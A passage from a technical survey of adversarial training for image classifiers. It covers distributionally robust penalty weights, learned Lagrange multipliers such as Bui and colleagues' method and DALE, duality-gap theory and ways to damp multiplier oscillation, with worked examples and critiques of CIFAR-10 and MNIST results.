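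For example, suppose the loss is sin z′, the cost is ½(z′ − z)² and the starting point is z = 0. Then L = 1. At γ = 2, the function sin z′ − (z′)² has one peak, near 0.45. At γ = 0.1, there are several peaks, including one near 1.4 and another near 7.1, and gradient ascent may stop at a peak that isn't the highest.

ReLU networks do not satisfy the smoothness condition, because their gradient jumps wherever a unit switches on or off. Sinha and colleagues therefore recommend smooth activation functions such as the exponential linear unit. With smooth networks and a large enough penalty weight, their algorithm provably converges to a stationary point (one where the gradient is zero) at the usual rate for non-convex training.

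In their main MNIST experiment, Sinha and colleagues set the penalty weight γ to 0.04 times the average length of an image vector, or about 0.37. The adversary's problem was then strongly concave for 98% of the training images. When they halved γ, the problem was no longer concave for more than 10% of the images. Their method did at least as well as the methods it was compared with against small perturbations, but worse against large ones. The theory applies only when γ is large, so the guarantees cover only weak adversaries. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their method is only a heuristic when γ is small.

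They calculated the budget after training by averaging the size of the perturbations that the adversary chose at the fixed penalty weight, then set the other methods' radius to match. When they applied the same penalty weight to MNIST networks trained in different ways, the average perturbation differed by orders of magnitude. The dependence on θ in the one-parameter example therefore appears in real networks too, and a penalty weight tuned for one network may give another a very different budget.

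### A valid bound and the best network

The bound γr + E[φ(z)] holds for every weight γ and every budget r, whatever weight was used in training. Sinha and colleagues extend it from the training images to the whole population by adding an error term that shrinks as the number of images grows. They acknowledge that this term may be too large to be useful for deep networks. Without it, the bound still holds on any given set of test images, including when the perturbation of each image must separately stay within the budget. But computing the bound requires the true value of φ. If gradient ascent stops at a lower local maximum, the computed value is too small and may no longer be a bound.

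Because the bound holds for all weights at once, one can train with one weight and then search for the weight that gives the tightest bound at the chosen r. This improves the certificate but doesn't change the network. Bai and colleagues (2025) point out that a fixed weight may be optimal for some budget, but nothing guarantees that it is even close to optimal for a given one. García Trillos and García Trillos note that if the loss is convex in the parameters and the set of parameters is convex, every budget has a weight for which the penalized and constrained problems have the same solution. Without convexity, the solutions may differ.

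The guarantee is in fact weaker than the one for a weight on clean loss. By Everett's theorem, a network that minimises R + w · C is the most robust one at its own level of clean loss. A network trained at a fixed γ need not be the best one even for the budget that γ implies. Consider two invented models whose loss is a constant plus θz, where z averages zero:

| Model | Constant | θ | Average φ at γ = 10 | Worst-case loss at r = 0.01 |
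|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.50 | 2 | 0.500 + 0.100 = 0.600 | 0.50 + 0.20 = 0.70 |
| E | 0.59 | 1 | 0.590 + 0.025 = 0.615 | 0.59 + 0.10 = 0.69 |

Training at γ = 10 selects D, although E has the lower worst-case loss at a perturbation budget of 0.01. The weight looks correct because the adversary uses exactly 0.01 on D. At the same weight, however, it uses only 0.0025 on E, so training compares the two models against adversaries of different strength. Everett's theorem guarantees that each perturbation is the most harmful one for the amount of budget it uses, but the theorem does not apply to the choice between the models.

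### Learning the price

Bui, Le and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training*, keep the budget and learn γ along with the network:

minimise γr + E[φ(z)] over θ and γ ≥ 0 together

A multiplier ν on clean loss works against the network, since training minimises the Lagrangian over θ and maximises it over ν. Here duality has already turned the adversary's maximisation into a minimisation over γ, so γ and θ lower the same quantity. The update follows the slope of the bound, with a learning rate η_γ:

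γ ← γ − η_γ · ( r − average cost of the current perturbations )

The penalty weight γ rises when the adversary's perturbations exceed the budget and falls when they stay under it. In the one-parameter example, an update raises γ by 0.24 · η_γ at γ = 2 but lowers it by only 0.0096 · η_γ at γ = 50, so a weight that starts far too high comes down slowly.

Minimising the bound over both the model and γ would select model E at γ = 5, where the bound equals E's worst-case loss of 0.69. But a procedure that improves one variable at a time can get stuck at D, because the best γ for D is 10 and the best model at γ = 10 is D. Learning γ removes the mismatch between the weight and the budget, but it does not guarantee the best network.

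Bui and colleagues show that ordinary adversarial training is a special case in which r = ε and the cost equals the distance for perturbations within the radius ε and is infinite beyond it. No allowed perturbation can then have a cost above r, so the cap on the average cost has no effect and the optimal weight is zero. To obtain a new method, they make the cost beyond ε finite, rising about 64 times as fast as it does within the radius with their CIFAR-10 settings.

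In each training step, the attack first takes ten gradient steps, as PGD does, but after each one it pulls the image back towards the original with a force proportional to γ, instead of cutting the perturbation off at the radius. The algorithm then updates γ from the average cost in the batch, and finally updates the network. Since all images share one γ, the perturbation of one image depends on how far the others have moved.

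The implementation departs from the theory on CIFAR-10, where the attack measures perturbations by squared Euclidean distance but the update of γ uses the largest change to any pixel value. The two updates therefore do not descend the same function.

It is also unclear how much γ limits the perturbations. On a synthetic data set, it fell to zero from every starting value, and Bui and colleagues report that it generally tended towards zero in training because the average perturbation stayed under the budget. At γ = 0, perturbations carry no penalty, and ten steps of 2/255 from a random start could move a colour value by as much as 28/255. But when they measured perturbations at the end of a training run, 78% of the values lay just beyond the radius of 8/255, and all of them were within 1.1 times that radius. An average above the budget should also have raised γ. Either γ was still positive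 in that run or something else limited the perturbations, and Bui and colleagues do not say which.

### Results with a learned price

Bui and colleagues added the learned price to PGD training, to TRADES and to MART, a relative of TRADES that puts more weight on images the network classifies with low confidence. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and tested it at radius 8/255 with 200-step PGD on all 10,000 test images and with AutoAttack on 1,000 of them:

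| Method | Standard: clean / PGD / AutoAttack (%) | Learned γ: clean / PGD / AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 86.4 / 46.0 / 42.5 | 86.4 / 48.9 / 44.8 |
| TRADES | 80.8 / 51.9 / 49.1 | 84.4 / 53.6 / 49.9 |
| MART | 81.9 / 53.3 / 48.2 | 80.1 / 54.1 / 49.1 |

They put the gain over PGD training at more than 3 points against every attack, but on CIFAR-10 the gain is 2.9 points under PGD and 2.3 under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack gains for TRADES and MART are less than a point, which could easily be sampling noise on 1,000 images. TRADES also gained 3.6 points of clean accuracy, whereas MART lost 1.8, so for MART the learned penalty weight may only have moved the network along the same trade-off curve between clean accuracy and robustness.

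A test with a larger network, a WideResNet, is more informative because it ran AutoAttack on all 10,000 test images. The learned weight raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.9 points for PGD training, 0.6 for TRADES and 0.5 for a third method that also perturbs the network's parameters. Clean accuracy fell slightly in all three cases. The gains were larger, about 1.5 to 6.5 points, under the Carlini–Wagner attack. This may be because the attack and the training penalty both measure perturbations by Euclidean distance.

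The most striking results are on MNIST, where models trained at radius 0.3 were tested against PGD at radius 0.375. Accuracy was 6.8% with standard PGD training and 79.2% with the learned penalty weight. With TRADES, the learned weight raised accuracy from 5.8% to 95.1%. Bui and colleagues report only PGD results at these larger radii, so gradient masking could account for part of the difference.

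They also varied a fixed γ, using the method of Sinha and colleagues on CIFAR-10:

| Fixed γ | Clean (%) | PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90.9 | 15.3 | 13.7 |
| 1 | 86.7 | 33.9 | 32.6 |
| 0.5 | 83.7 | 40.9 | 39.8 |
| 0.25 | 79.4 | 45.4 | 43.6 |
| 0.1 | 71.6 | 47.5 | 45.2 |
| 0.05 | 65.0 | 46.6 | 43.4 |

Lowering the weight γ strengthens the adversary, and robust accuracy rises until γ = 0.1 and then falls. At γ = 0.1, the network is slightly more accurate under AutoAttack than one trained using PGD with the learned weight (45.2% against 44.8%), but its clean accuracy is almost 15 points lower. At γ = 1, clean accuracy is about the same as with the learned weight, but accuracy under AutoAttack is 12 points lower.

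Most of the difference must have a cause other than learning γ. Standard PGD training, which has no penalty weight to learn, reaches 86.4% clean accuracy and 42.5% under AutoAttack. Its AutoAttack accuracy is about 10 points higher than that of the method with γ fixed at 1, at similar clean accuracy. The fixed-weight method also uses a different penalty function, which doesn't rise steeply at the radius, and its objective has no separate clean loss.

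A better control tests whether the learned weight helps only by allowing slightly larger perturbations. Bui and colleagues repeated PGD training with the radius raised from 0.031 to 0.034, the average size of their own method's perturbations, and to 0.037. Accuracy under PGD at 8/255 was 46.0% with the original radius, 46.7% with 0.034, 44.9% with 0.037, and 48.9% with the learned weight, so a larger radius alone does not produce the gain. The softened cost function has not been tested with γ held constant. If it did equally well, the gain would come from the soft boundary and not from learning the weight.

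### Later tests and robust overfitting

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, provide an independent test. They study robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack on test images peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then declines for the rest of training. They trained each network for 200 epochs with three random seeds and measured accuracy under ten-step PGD at its best epoch and at the last one. Their own method, SR-WDRO, uses the same update for γ:

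| Data and network | Training | Clean (%) | PGD, best epoch (%) | PGD, last epoch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | PGD | 84.80 | 52.91 | 45.16 |
| | PGD with learned γ | 83.87 | 53.23 | 46.60 |
| | SR-WDRO | 83.34 | 51.95 | 48.58 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | PGD | 86.51 | 55.64 | 48.81 |
| | PGD with learned γ | 85.99 | 55.82 | 49.01 |
| | SR-WDRO | 84.52 | 53.87 | 51.26 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | PGD | 57.42 | 29.37 | 21.87 |
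| | PGD with learned γ | 56.20 | 29.35 | 22.07 |
| | SR-WDRO | 56.71 | 28.95 | 23.09 |

Little of the advantage that Bui and colleagues reported remains when runs are repeated and the best epoch is selected. At that epoch, the learned weight changed accuracy under PGD by 0.3 points or less, which is no more than the variation between seeds. At the last epoch, it added 1.4 points for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 points in the other two cases, and overfitting was nearly as severe as without it. Under AutoAttack, the learned weight raised the accuracy of the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 41.6% to 42.8%, about half the gain originally reported. The learned weight lowered clean accuracy by 0.5 to 1.2 points.

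After the attack has produced the perturbed images, SR-WDRO adds a second step to each update that gives more weight to the images with high loss. A statistical budget limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence of these weights from equal weights. The reasoning is that a finite training set may contain too few hard cases. For the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the method reduced the decline in accuracy between the best and last epochs from 6.6 to 3.4 points and had the highest final accuracy. But its best epoch was worse than that of either alternative on both data sets, so someone who stops training early would do better without it.

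Liu and colleagues set the statistical budget by hand. They use 0.1 because clean accuracy fell from 84.8% at a budget of 0 to 80.4% at 0.2. They also prove that, with high probability, the robust loss on new data is no higher than their training loss with a slightly larger transport budget. This guarantee is of little use for CIFAR-10. It requires the statistical budget times the number of images to exceed the number of small balls needed to cover the space of images, multiplied by a logarithm. For CIFAR-10, the budget times the number of images is 0.1 × 50,000 = 5,000. Liu and colleagues put the dataset's intrinsic dimension at about 26, so even two balls per dimension would make 2²⁶, or about 67 million, far more than 5,000.

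### A first-order approximation instead of a multiplier

If the budget is small, the adversary's gain can be estimated from gradients, without any price. Write δ for the cap on the root mean square perturbation, so that δ = √r when the cost is squared distance. In their 2023 paper, Bai and colleagues adapt an earlier result on the sensitivity of such problems:

S = S₀ + δ · Υ + a remainder that shrinks faster than δ

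Here S₀ is the average loss without an adversary, and Υ is the root mean square size of the loss gradient with respect to the input. García Trillos and García Trillos prove that the remainder is at most proportional to δ² if the second derivatives of the loss are bounded. The one-parameter example has no remainder because its gradient is θ everywhere. With θ = 2 and δ = 0.1, the added loss is 0.2. For a loss of z² at the single point z = 1, the approximation gives 1.20 at δ = 0.1 and 1.40 at δ = 0.2, while the true values are 1.21 and 1.44.

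By the same result, the attack divides its budget by moving each image a distance of δ times the size of its gradient, divided by Υ. If two images have gradients of size 1 and 3, then Υ = √5, about 2.24, and the images move by 0.45δ and 1.34δ. The mean of the squared distances is δ², so the attack uses the whole budget.

The approximation replaces the search for γ with a formula. The right γ is the rate at which S rises with r, and differentiating Υ · √r gives γ ≈ Υ/(2√r), which is 10 in the example. The formula still requires Υ, which depends on the whole data set and changes with every update of the network. In 2025, Bai and colleagues estimated Υ anew for each batch from a random tenth of the training images. They then gave the batch a larger or smaller share of the budget according to its own gradients, and ran a 20-step attack within that share. They report that using only the newest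 estimate always worked better than averaging it with older ones, but for the TRADES network at the higher of two learning rates, the averaged estimate gave 47.9% accuracy under the distributional attack and the newest one gave 45.2%.

They did not train networks from scratch. They took five robust networks from RobustBench and trained each for up to 20 more epochs on the original CIFAR-10 images. The table gives the best of eight configurations for each network, with accuracy under 20-step attacks and a budget of 8/255:

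| Data used in the original training | Clean, before → after (%) | Radius for each image, before → after (%) | Shared budget, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only (TRADES) | 84.92 → 83.71 | 57.05 → 59.99 | 42.99 → 50.53 |
| CIFAR-10 only | 86.54 → 85.44 | 60.14 → 62.12 | 43.76 → 53.42 |
| Additional real images | 89.48 → 85.93 | 66.44 → 63.39 | 50.99 → 52.14 |
| 20 million synthetic images | 92.16 → 88.88 | 70.92 → 68.71 | 53.16 → 58.02 |
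| 20 million synthetic images | 92.44 → 91.45 | 70.62 → 69.19 | 52.14 → 55.93 |

Accuracy against the shared budget rose by 1 to 10 points for all five networks, but clean accuracy fell for all of them. Accuracy against the usual adversary rose for two networks and fell for three. Bai and colleagues describe the original robustness as maintained, which overstates the result for those three. They attribute the three networks' losses to fine-tuning on the 50,000 original images after pre-training on much larger sets.

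The experiment shows that training can target a stated budget without a multiplier, but not that this works better than using a fixed or learned one, because Bai and colleagues tested neither. They also did not fine-tune the same networks against ordinary PGD for 20 epochs, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from the extra training. Testing against an adversary with a shared budget is nevertheless an advance. As they observed in 2023, earlier papers used such an adversary to motivate their training methods but tested them with a fixed radius for each image. Bui and colleagues did this, as did Liu and colleagues in 2025, so neither group's results measure robustness to the adversary that γ was meant to control.

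### The weight that stays fixed

None of these methods learns how much clean accuracy to give up for robustness. Bui and colleagues set β, the weight on the robust term, to 6 for TRADES and 5 for MART on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and to 1 for every method on MNIST. Bai and colleagues also use β = 6. The objective of Sinha and colleagues has no separate clean loss and therefore no β, so γ controls both the strength of the adversary and the balance between clean and robust accuracy. This is why clean accuracy varied by 26 points in the experiment with different fixed values of γ. The main version of SR-WDRO has no clean term either.

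Learning γ makes β easier to change. Multiplying the robust term by β makes the adversary gain β times as much from each perturbation, so the γ needed to keep perturbations within a given budget is also β times as large. Someone using a fixed γ would have to retune it for every β, whereas a learned γ can adjust automatically. But someone still has to choose β, and in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Zhang and colleagues, changing β affected both clean and robust accuracy more than learning γ does.

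## Learning the weight from a limit on clean loss

Dual Adversarial Learning (DALE), the method of Robey and colleagues, learns the weight ν on the clean loss during training, adjusting it so that this loss meets a stated limit ρ. A theorem supports this approach, but it applies to an idealised version of the training.

### How DALE trains a network

DALE starts at ν = 0 and repeats three steps. It first perturbs each training image much as PGD does, but adds random noise to the gradient before taking its sign:

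δ ← Π[ δ + η · sign( ∇ log ℓ(f(x + δ), y) + √(2ηT) · ξ ) ]

Here ξ is Laplace noise, and the temperature T sets its strength. Taking the logarithm of the loss does not change the direction of its gradient, so at T = 0 this is an ordinary PGD step.

Robey and colleagues add the noise because they showed that an average over a suitable distribution of perturbations can replace the maximum in the robust loss. They approximate this distribution by making each perturbation's probability proportional to its loss, which weakens the adversary. If half of the allowed perturbations cause a loss of 1 and half a loss of 3, the weighted average is (1 × 1 + 3 × 3)/(1 + 3) = 2.5, below the maximum of 3. In practice they use very little noise. On CIFAR-10 they set the noise coefficient √(2ηT) to 10⁻⁴ because robustness began to fall above that value.

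The second step updates the network by gradient descent on the robust loss plus ν times the clean loss. The third step compares the clean loss with the limit, using a dual step size η_ν:

ν ← max( 0, ν + η_ν · [ C(θ) − ρ ] )

With invented clean losses, a limit of 0.8 and a dual step size of 0.5, the first six updates might look like this:

| Update | Clean loss | Clean loss minus limit | New ν |
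|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.30 | +1.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1.40 | +0.60 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 1.00 | +0.20 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 0.70 | −0.10 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.75 | −0.05 | 0.975 |

The multiplier ν accumulates past violations of the limit ρ, so it is still high when the clean loss first meets the limit, and it comes down slowly. It stops changing only if the clean loss equals ρ, or if ν is zero and the clean loss is below ρ. In a CIFAR-10 run that Robey and colleagues plot, ν rises for several epochs until the clean loss meets the limit, then declines. They used a much smaller dual step size of 0.001 and trained for 200 epochs so that ν could settle before the first cut in the learning rate.

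On CIFAR-10, Robey and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence for both DALE's attack and its robust term, so the network minimises a divergence plus ν times the clean loss. Dividing by ν gives the TRADES loss with β = 1/ν, so this version of DALE is TRADES with a learned β, apart from the noise in the attack. At ν = 0 the network minimises only the divergence, so a network that gives every image the same prediction is optimal. Its clean loss is at least about 2.3, which exceeds any useful limit and pushes ν up.

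### The near-optimality theorem

The theory behind DALE comes from Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*. They ask when a learner that sees only a sample of the data can find a model that is nearly optimal and nearly meets its constraints on new data. Robey and colleagues adapt their answer to robust training. Let P be the lowest robust loss on the whole population among networks with a clean loss of at most ρ. Let D̂ be the dual value on the training images, where R̂ and Ĉ are the two training losses:

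D̂ = max over ν ≥ 0 of min over θ of { R̂(θ) + ν · [ Ĉ(θ) − ρ ] }

The theorem of Robey and colleagues states that, with high probability,

|P − D̂| ≤ Gμ + (1 + ν̄) · ζ

and that at the best multiplier, at least one minimiser of the training Lagrangian has a clean loss of at most ρ + ζ_C on new data. Here ν̄ is the largest of the optimal multipliers involved, and the other symbols come from the theorem's assumptions.

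The class of networks must be rich, meaning that for any two networks in the class and any weighted average of their outputs, the class contains a network whose outputs are within μ of that average on every input. A smaller μ means a richer class. The proof requires this property for averages of any number of networks, not just two.

At least one network must also have a clean loss below ρ − Gμ. An ordinary, non-robust network usually will, unless ρ is very low.

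Both losses must converge uniformly, with the margins ζ_R and ζ_C introduced earlier, and ζ is the larger of the two. Uniform convergence is unproven for the robust loss of deep networks in general.

Finally, the loss must be convex in the network's output, though not necessarily in its parameters. It must also be bounded and change by at most G times any change in the output. Cross-entropy is convex in the predicted probabilities, but it is unbounded, and its slope grows without limit as the probability of the correct label approaches zero. If a network never gave the correct label a probability below 0.01, the loss would be at most 4.6 and G would be 100. Keeping Gμ below 0.1 would then require μ below 0.001, and μ is hard to determine for a real network. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect a small duality gap in a rich class, but no usable estimate of its size.

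### Why richness shrinks the gap

The losses are convex in the outputs, though not in the parameters. Averaging the outputs of two networks therefore gives a clean loss no greater than the average of their clean losses. The same holds for the robust loss, because a maximum of convex functions is convex. In the earlier example of three networks, averaging the outputs of A and C equally would give a clean loss of at most 0.5 and a robust loss of at most 1.5, which beats B. A rich class contains a single network that comes within Gμ of both figures, so that network can replace the coin toss.

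Ignoring sampling error, we can turn this into a bound on the gap in two steps. Let P̃ be the lowest robust loss that any averaged output can achieve under the stricter limit ρ − Gμ, and let ν̃ be the multiplier for that problem.

- Some network is within μ of the best averaged output. Its clean loss is at most ρ and its robust loss is at most P̃ + Gμ, so P ≤ P̃ + Gμ.
- At ν̃, no network brings the Lagrangian for the stricter limit below P̃. Returning to the limit ρ lowers the Lagrangian by ν̃Gμ, so the dual value D is at least P̃ − ν̃Gμ.

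Together these give P − D ≤ (1 + ν̃) · Gμ, the same bound that Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021) obtain in *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*. The right-hand side in Robey and colleagues' theorem is only Gμ, because their proof moves between the two limits without subtracting ν̃Gμ.

Without the missing factor, the bound can be smaller than the actual gap. Suppose the correct output is always 0, the loss is the output's distance from 0, and the class has two networks. Network F outputs 0 on clean images and 2 on perturbed ones, while network H outputs 1 on both. Under a limit of 0.9 on clean loss, only F qualifies, so P = 2. The dual value peaks at ν = 1, where both networks give 1.1, so the gap is 0.9. Any average of the two networks' outputs is within 0.5 of one of them, so μ = 0.5, and G = 1. The bound is therefore 0.5 without the factor, which is less than the gap, and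 1.0 with the factor and ν̃ = 1.

The complete bound is then (1 + ν̄) · (Gμ + ζ), as in the theorem of Chamon and colleagues, so the guarantee weakens as the multiplier grows. They show that the multiplier is at most B/ξ if no loss exceeds B and some network has a loss ξ below the limit. With B = 4.6 and ξ = 0.1, the multiplier could be as large as 46. Chamon and Ribeiro concede that such estimates are often too loose to be informative.

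A larger architecture reduces μ but tends to increase ζ, because a richer class needs more data to generalise. For any fixed class, more data shrinks only ζ. Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026), in *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes*, eliminate the error that μ causes in the estimate of the optimal value by letting the class grow with the number of samples. Their proof covers kernel methods, which build a predictor from similarities between data points, but not networks such as a ResNet.

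### From a small gap to a usable network

A small gap means that the dual value is close to the best robust loss, but the user still needs a network. The theorem guarantees that one minimiser nearly meets the limit, but it does not bound that network's robust loss. On the training images, the minimiser's robust loss is D̂ + ν · (ρ − Ĉ), so it exceeds the dual value by ν for each unit that the clean loss is below the limit. For example, network A has a clean loss 0.3 below the limit at ν = 1.67, so its robust loss is 0.5 above the dual value.

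Training may also return a minimiser whose clean loss exceeds the limit, as network C's does. Rahimi and colleagues explain that without convexity, the dual problem determines only an average of the clean losses of several near-minimisers. They define a "closure-realization gap", which measures how far the constraint values implied by the dual problem can be from those of optimal solutions. The gap is zero if the dual function has a single slope at its peak. With networks A and C, the slope jumps from +0.3 to −0.3 there.

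The theorem also assumes exact minimisation over networks and exact maximisation over perturbations. Chamon and Ribeiro relax the first assumption by showing that if training brings the Lagrangian to within τ of its minimum before each multiplier update, the Lagrangian's final value is close to P, with an error that depends on τ and the dual step size. DALE doesn't train to a near-minimum before each update of ν, because that would mean training a new network every time. Chamon and Ribeiro state that their convergence guarantee no longer holds for such alternating updates, although they report good results when they update the multiplier once per epoch. Robey and colleagues also acknowledge that the convergence of these methods is poorly understood when the loss is not convex in the parameters.

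One guarantee survives all of this, but it applies to an average. Since the max in the update can only raise ν, each update adds at least η_ν · (C − ρ) to it. Summing over n updates from ν = 0 gives

average clean loss over the updates ≤ ρ + ν_n / (η_ν · n)

where ν_n is the multiplier after the last update. In the invented run, the average clean loss is 1.125, and the bound is 0.8 + 0.975/(0.5 × 6), also 1.125. If ν were still about 1 after 100 updates, the average could be no higher than 0.82. This needs neither convexity nor accurate minimisation, as long as ν does not keep growing. But it averages over networks from different moments in training, and the last one may be well above the limit. With sufficiently accurate minimisation, Chamon and colleagues prove that choosing one of these networks at random for each prediction is both nearly optimal and nearly within the limit. To use this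 result, one would have to store every network.

Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024), in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, give conditions under which a single network is enough. They compare the problem over networks with the same problem over a larger, convex set of functions. If the objective is strongly convex in the function, each multiplier has only one minimiser in the larger set, which excludes ties like the one between A and C. They also assume smooth losses, a stricter form of feasibility and constraints that can vary independently near the optimum. Under these conditions, every network that minimises the Lagrangian at the best multiplier has constraint values close to those of the solution over the larger set. The bound on the difference shrinks in proportion to √μ. A further result allows approximate minimisation and applies at the multiplier that reached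 the highest dual value during training.

Their experiment trains a two-layer network to predict reoffending on COMPAS, a data set of criminal records, with limits on how much its predictions may change with a person's gender or race. The network broke at least one limit on 85% of the plotted iterations. Even so, the last network was about as accurate and fair as one chosen at random from the stored networks. Raising the network's capacity cut the largest violation by up to a factor of ten, as the theory predicts.

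Robust training does not meet these conditions, however. The robust loss is not smooth, because its slope jumps when a different perturbation becomes the worst one. It is also not strongly convex, because it depends only on the network's output on the worst perturbation. The COMPAS result makes it plausible that DALE's last network is good enough, but no theorem here proves it.

### Whether the weight needs to be learned

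The two main arguments for learning the weight depend on opposite conditions. A fixed weight can be far from the constrained optimum if the duality gap is large, but the guarantee for the learned multiplier is useful only if the gap is small.

Suppose the gap is small and ν̂ is the best multiplier. The objective with fixed weight w = ν̂ has the same minimisers as the Lagrangian at ν̂, so the theorem also guarantees that it has a nearly feasible minimiser. Learning the multiplier makes it possible to find ν̂ without training many networks.

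Bisection can also find ν̂. If training reaches exact minimisers, raising w never increases the clean loss, so the clean loss from each run determines whether the next weight should be higher or lower. Ten runs would narrow the range to about a thousandth of its original width. DALE searches for the weight within a single run. On CIFAR-10, Robey and colleagues report 421 seconds per epoch for DALE and 422 for TRADES. At 200 epochs, DALE takes about 23 hours, against 14 for TRADES on the 120-epoch schedule that they describe as standard. Chamon and colleagues needed two to five times as many epochs for their constrained networks as for adversarial training. Both are well below the training time for ten runs, though this excludes the runs needed to tune DALE's own settings.

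If the gap is large, plain multiplier updates can fail along with fixed weights. Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro (2025), in *AL-CoLe*, propose an augmented Lagrangian for this case, which adds a squared penalty. Writing v for C(θ) − ρ, the objective is

R(θ) + ν · v + b · v², as long as v is above −ν/(2b)

and below that point the two added terms stay constant at −ν²/(4b). With ν = 1.67 and b = 2, networks A, B and C score 1.68, 1.60 and 1.68, so B finally wins. It also wins with ν fixed at zero and b = 10, where the scores are 2.0, 1.6 and 1.9. In this example, what makes B reachable is a penalty that depends on the limit and grows faster than the violation. Learning ν is unnecessary.

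Boero and colleagues prove that the augmented problem has no duality gap under fairly mild conditions, and that increasingly accurate minimisers come to satisfy the constraints. One condition is that the networks that do well on the objective and nearly meet the constraints form a closed and bounded set. Unrestricted ReLU networks violate this because repeatedly doubling the weights in one layer and halving them in the next leaves the outputs unchanged. The proof that a finite best multiplier exists also requires losses with continuous second derivatives, which ReLUs rule out. On COMPAS, changing a person's gender altered 1.5% of predictions with the augmented method, compared with 7.6% for the plain method's final network. Boero and colleagues did not test the augmented method on adversarial training.

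Another argument for learning the weight is that gradient descent can end in different places depending on the weights it used earlier, whereas under exact minimisation the network depends only on the final weight. Chamon and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to minimise clean loss under a limit on its loss under PGD, so their multiplier weights the robust term. The multiplier rose above 200 early in training and ended between 0 and 0.5. When they trained the constrained network further on clean loss alone, it became less robust but remained more robust than a network trained on clean loss from a random start. The early emphasis on robustness had a lasting effect, which training from scratch at the small final weight might not reproduce. This is an advantage over a constant weight, but a preset schedule that starts high and ends low might achieve the same.

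### Choosing the limit

A limit ρ on clean loss is easier to interpret than a weight w because it keeps its meaning when the rest of the training setup changes. If a researcher increases the perturbation radius or replaces the robust loss with a divergence, ρ still refers to the same clean performance, but w will probably need to change.

The results of Robey and colleagues support this. They trained a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50 at each of eleven limits from 0.1 to 1.1, and the two networks' clean accuracies were within 1.7 points of each other at every limit. But the limit that gave the highest accuracy under PGD was 1.1 for the ResNet-18 and 0.6 for the ResNet-50. A limit thus seems to transfer well between networks for controlling clean performance, but less well for maximizing robustness.

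The link between loss and accuracy is only empirical. A network that gives the correct label a probability of 0.45 on every image has a clean loss of 0.8. It gets every image right if it spreads the remaining 0.55 evenly over the other nine classes, but every image wrong if it puts all of it on one of them. Someone who needs 85% accuracy therefore has to use earlier runs to find the loss that usually goes with it. Chamon and colleagues take a more direct approach and constrain an error rate. Their theory covers such non-convex losses if the number of classes is finite, no single input has positive probability, and functions in the convex set can be combined by using one on some inputs and another on the rest. For training, they replace the error count with a smooth approximation. They demonstrate this for fairness, not for robustness.

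One objection is that ρ is just another number to tune. Chamon and colleagues chose their limits on adversarial loss by trial and error, to reach particular levels of adversarial accuracy. Robey and colleagues present DALE as avoiding a hand-tuned weight, but they had to choose ρ, the noise coefficient and the dual step size. They tried dual step sizes from 0.0001 to 0.1. If the aim is the best score on a benchmark, the objection is correct, because searching over eleven limits takes at least as many runs as searching over ten weights.

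The objection no longer holds when the limit comes from outside the training process, for example from a product that must keep a certain level of ordinary performance. The user then doesn't need to search over ρ and only has to allow a margin for new data. If clean loss is typically 0.1 higher on held-out images than in training, keeping it below 0.8 on new images requires a training limit of about 0.7.

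The multiplier is also useful when the limit is flexible. If the gap is small and training has come close to the optimum, the final ν approximates the rate at which loosening the limit would lower the robust loss, as in the convex case. If ν has fallen to zero, loosening the limit would not lower the robust loss. If ν keeps growing, the limit is probably stricter than the network can meet.

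## Keeping learned weights stable

A learned multiplier can swing up and down throughout training, and the clean loss swings with it. The final network may therefore meet or miss its limit depending on when training stops. Two standard changes to the updates damp these swings, but researchers have tested them mainly on tasks other than robust training.

### Why the multiplier overshoots

The basic update, which DALE uses, makes ν a running total of past violations v = C(θ) − ρ, each multiplied by the dual step size η_ν. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, identify this as integral control, which tends to react late. The multiplier keeps growing until the clean loss falls to the limit ρ. The loss then drops well below ρ before ν has fallen far enough to let it rise past the limit again. In one of their runs, which trained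 a simulated robot under a limit on unsafe behaviour, the multiplier lagged a quarter of a cycle behind the constraint throughout training.

Such problems discouraged early use of multipliers in deep learning. Kervadec, Dolz and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Deep Networks*, cite two studies on image segmentation and human poses in which a simple quadratic penalty on violations did better than learned multipliers. They propose avoiding multiplier updates by using a series of barrier-like penalties.

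In 1987, Platt and Barr, in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, explained the swings by comparing training to a weight on a spring. Take one parameter x, an objective f and very small steps. Combining the updates of x and ν gives

ẍ + A · ẋ + η_ν · v · v′ = 0, with A = f″ + ν · v″

Here ẋ and ẍ are the speed and acceleration of x during training, v′ is the slope of the violation, and A is the curvature of the Lagrangian in x. The last term pulls x towards the limit like a spring, which gets stiffer as the dual step size increases. A acts as friction, so the swings die out if A is positive and grow if it is negative.

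In the earlier problem of minimising cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, the Lagrangian is concave for every multiplier, so the friction A = −cos x − ν · sin x is always negative. For ε = 0.5 it is about −1.15 at the solution, and training moves away from the solution even if x and ν start very close to it. A smaller dual step size weakens the spring but doesn't make the friction positive. Ramirez and colleagues report that with basic updates, x either oscillates around the solution or stops at one end of its range, depending on ε.

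### Damping the updates

For the network, the squared penalty b · v² in the augmented Lagrangian has the same effect as replacing ν with ν + 2b · v, or with zero if that sum is negative. With a learning rate η_θ, the updates are

θ ← θ − η_θ · [ ∇R(θ) + max(0, ν + 2b · v) · ∇C(θ) ]

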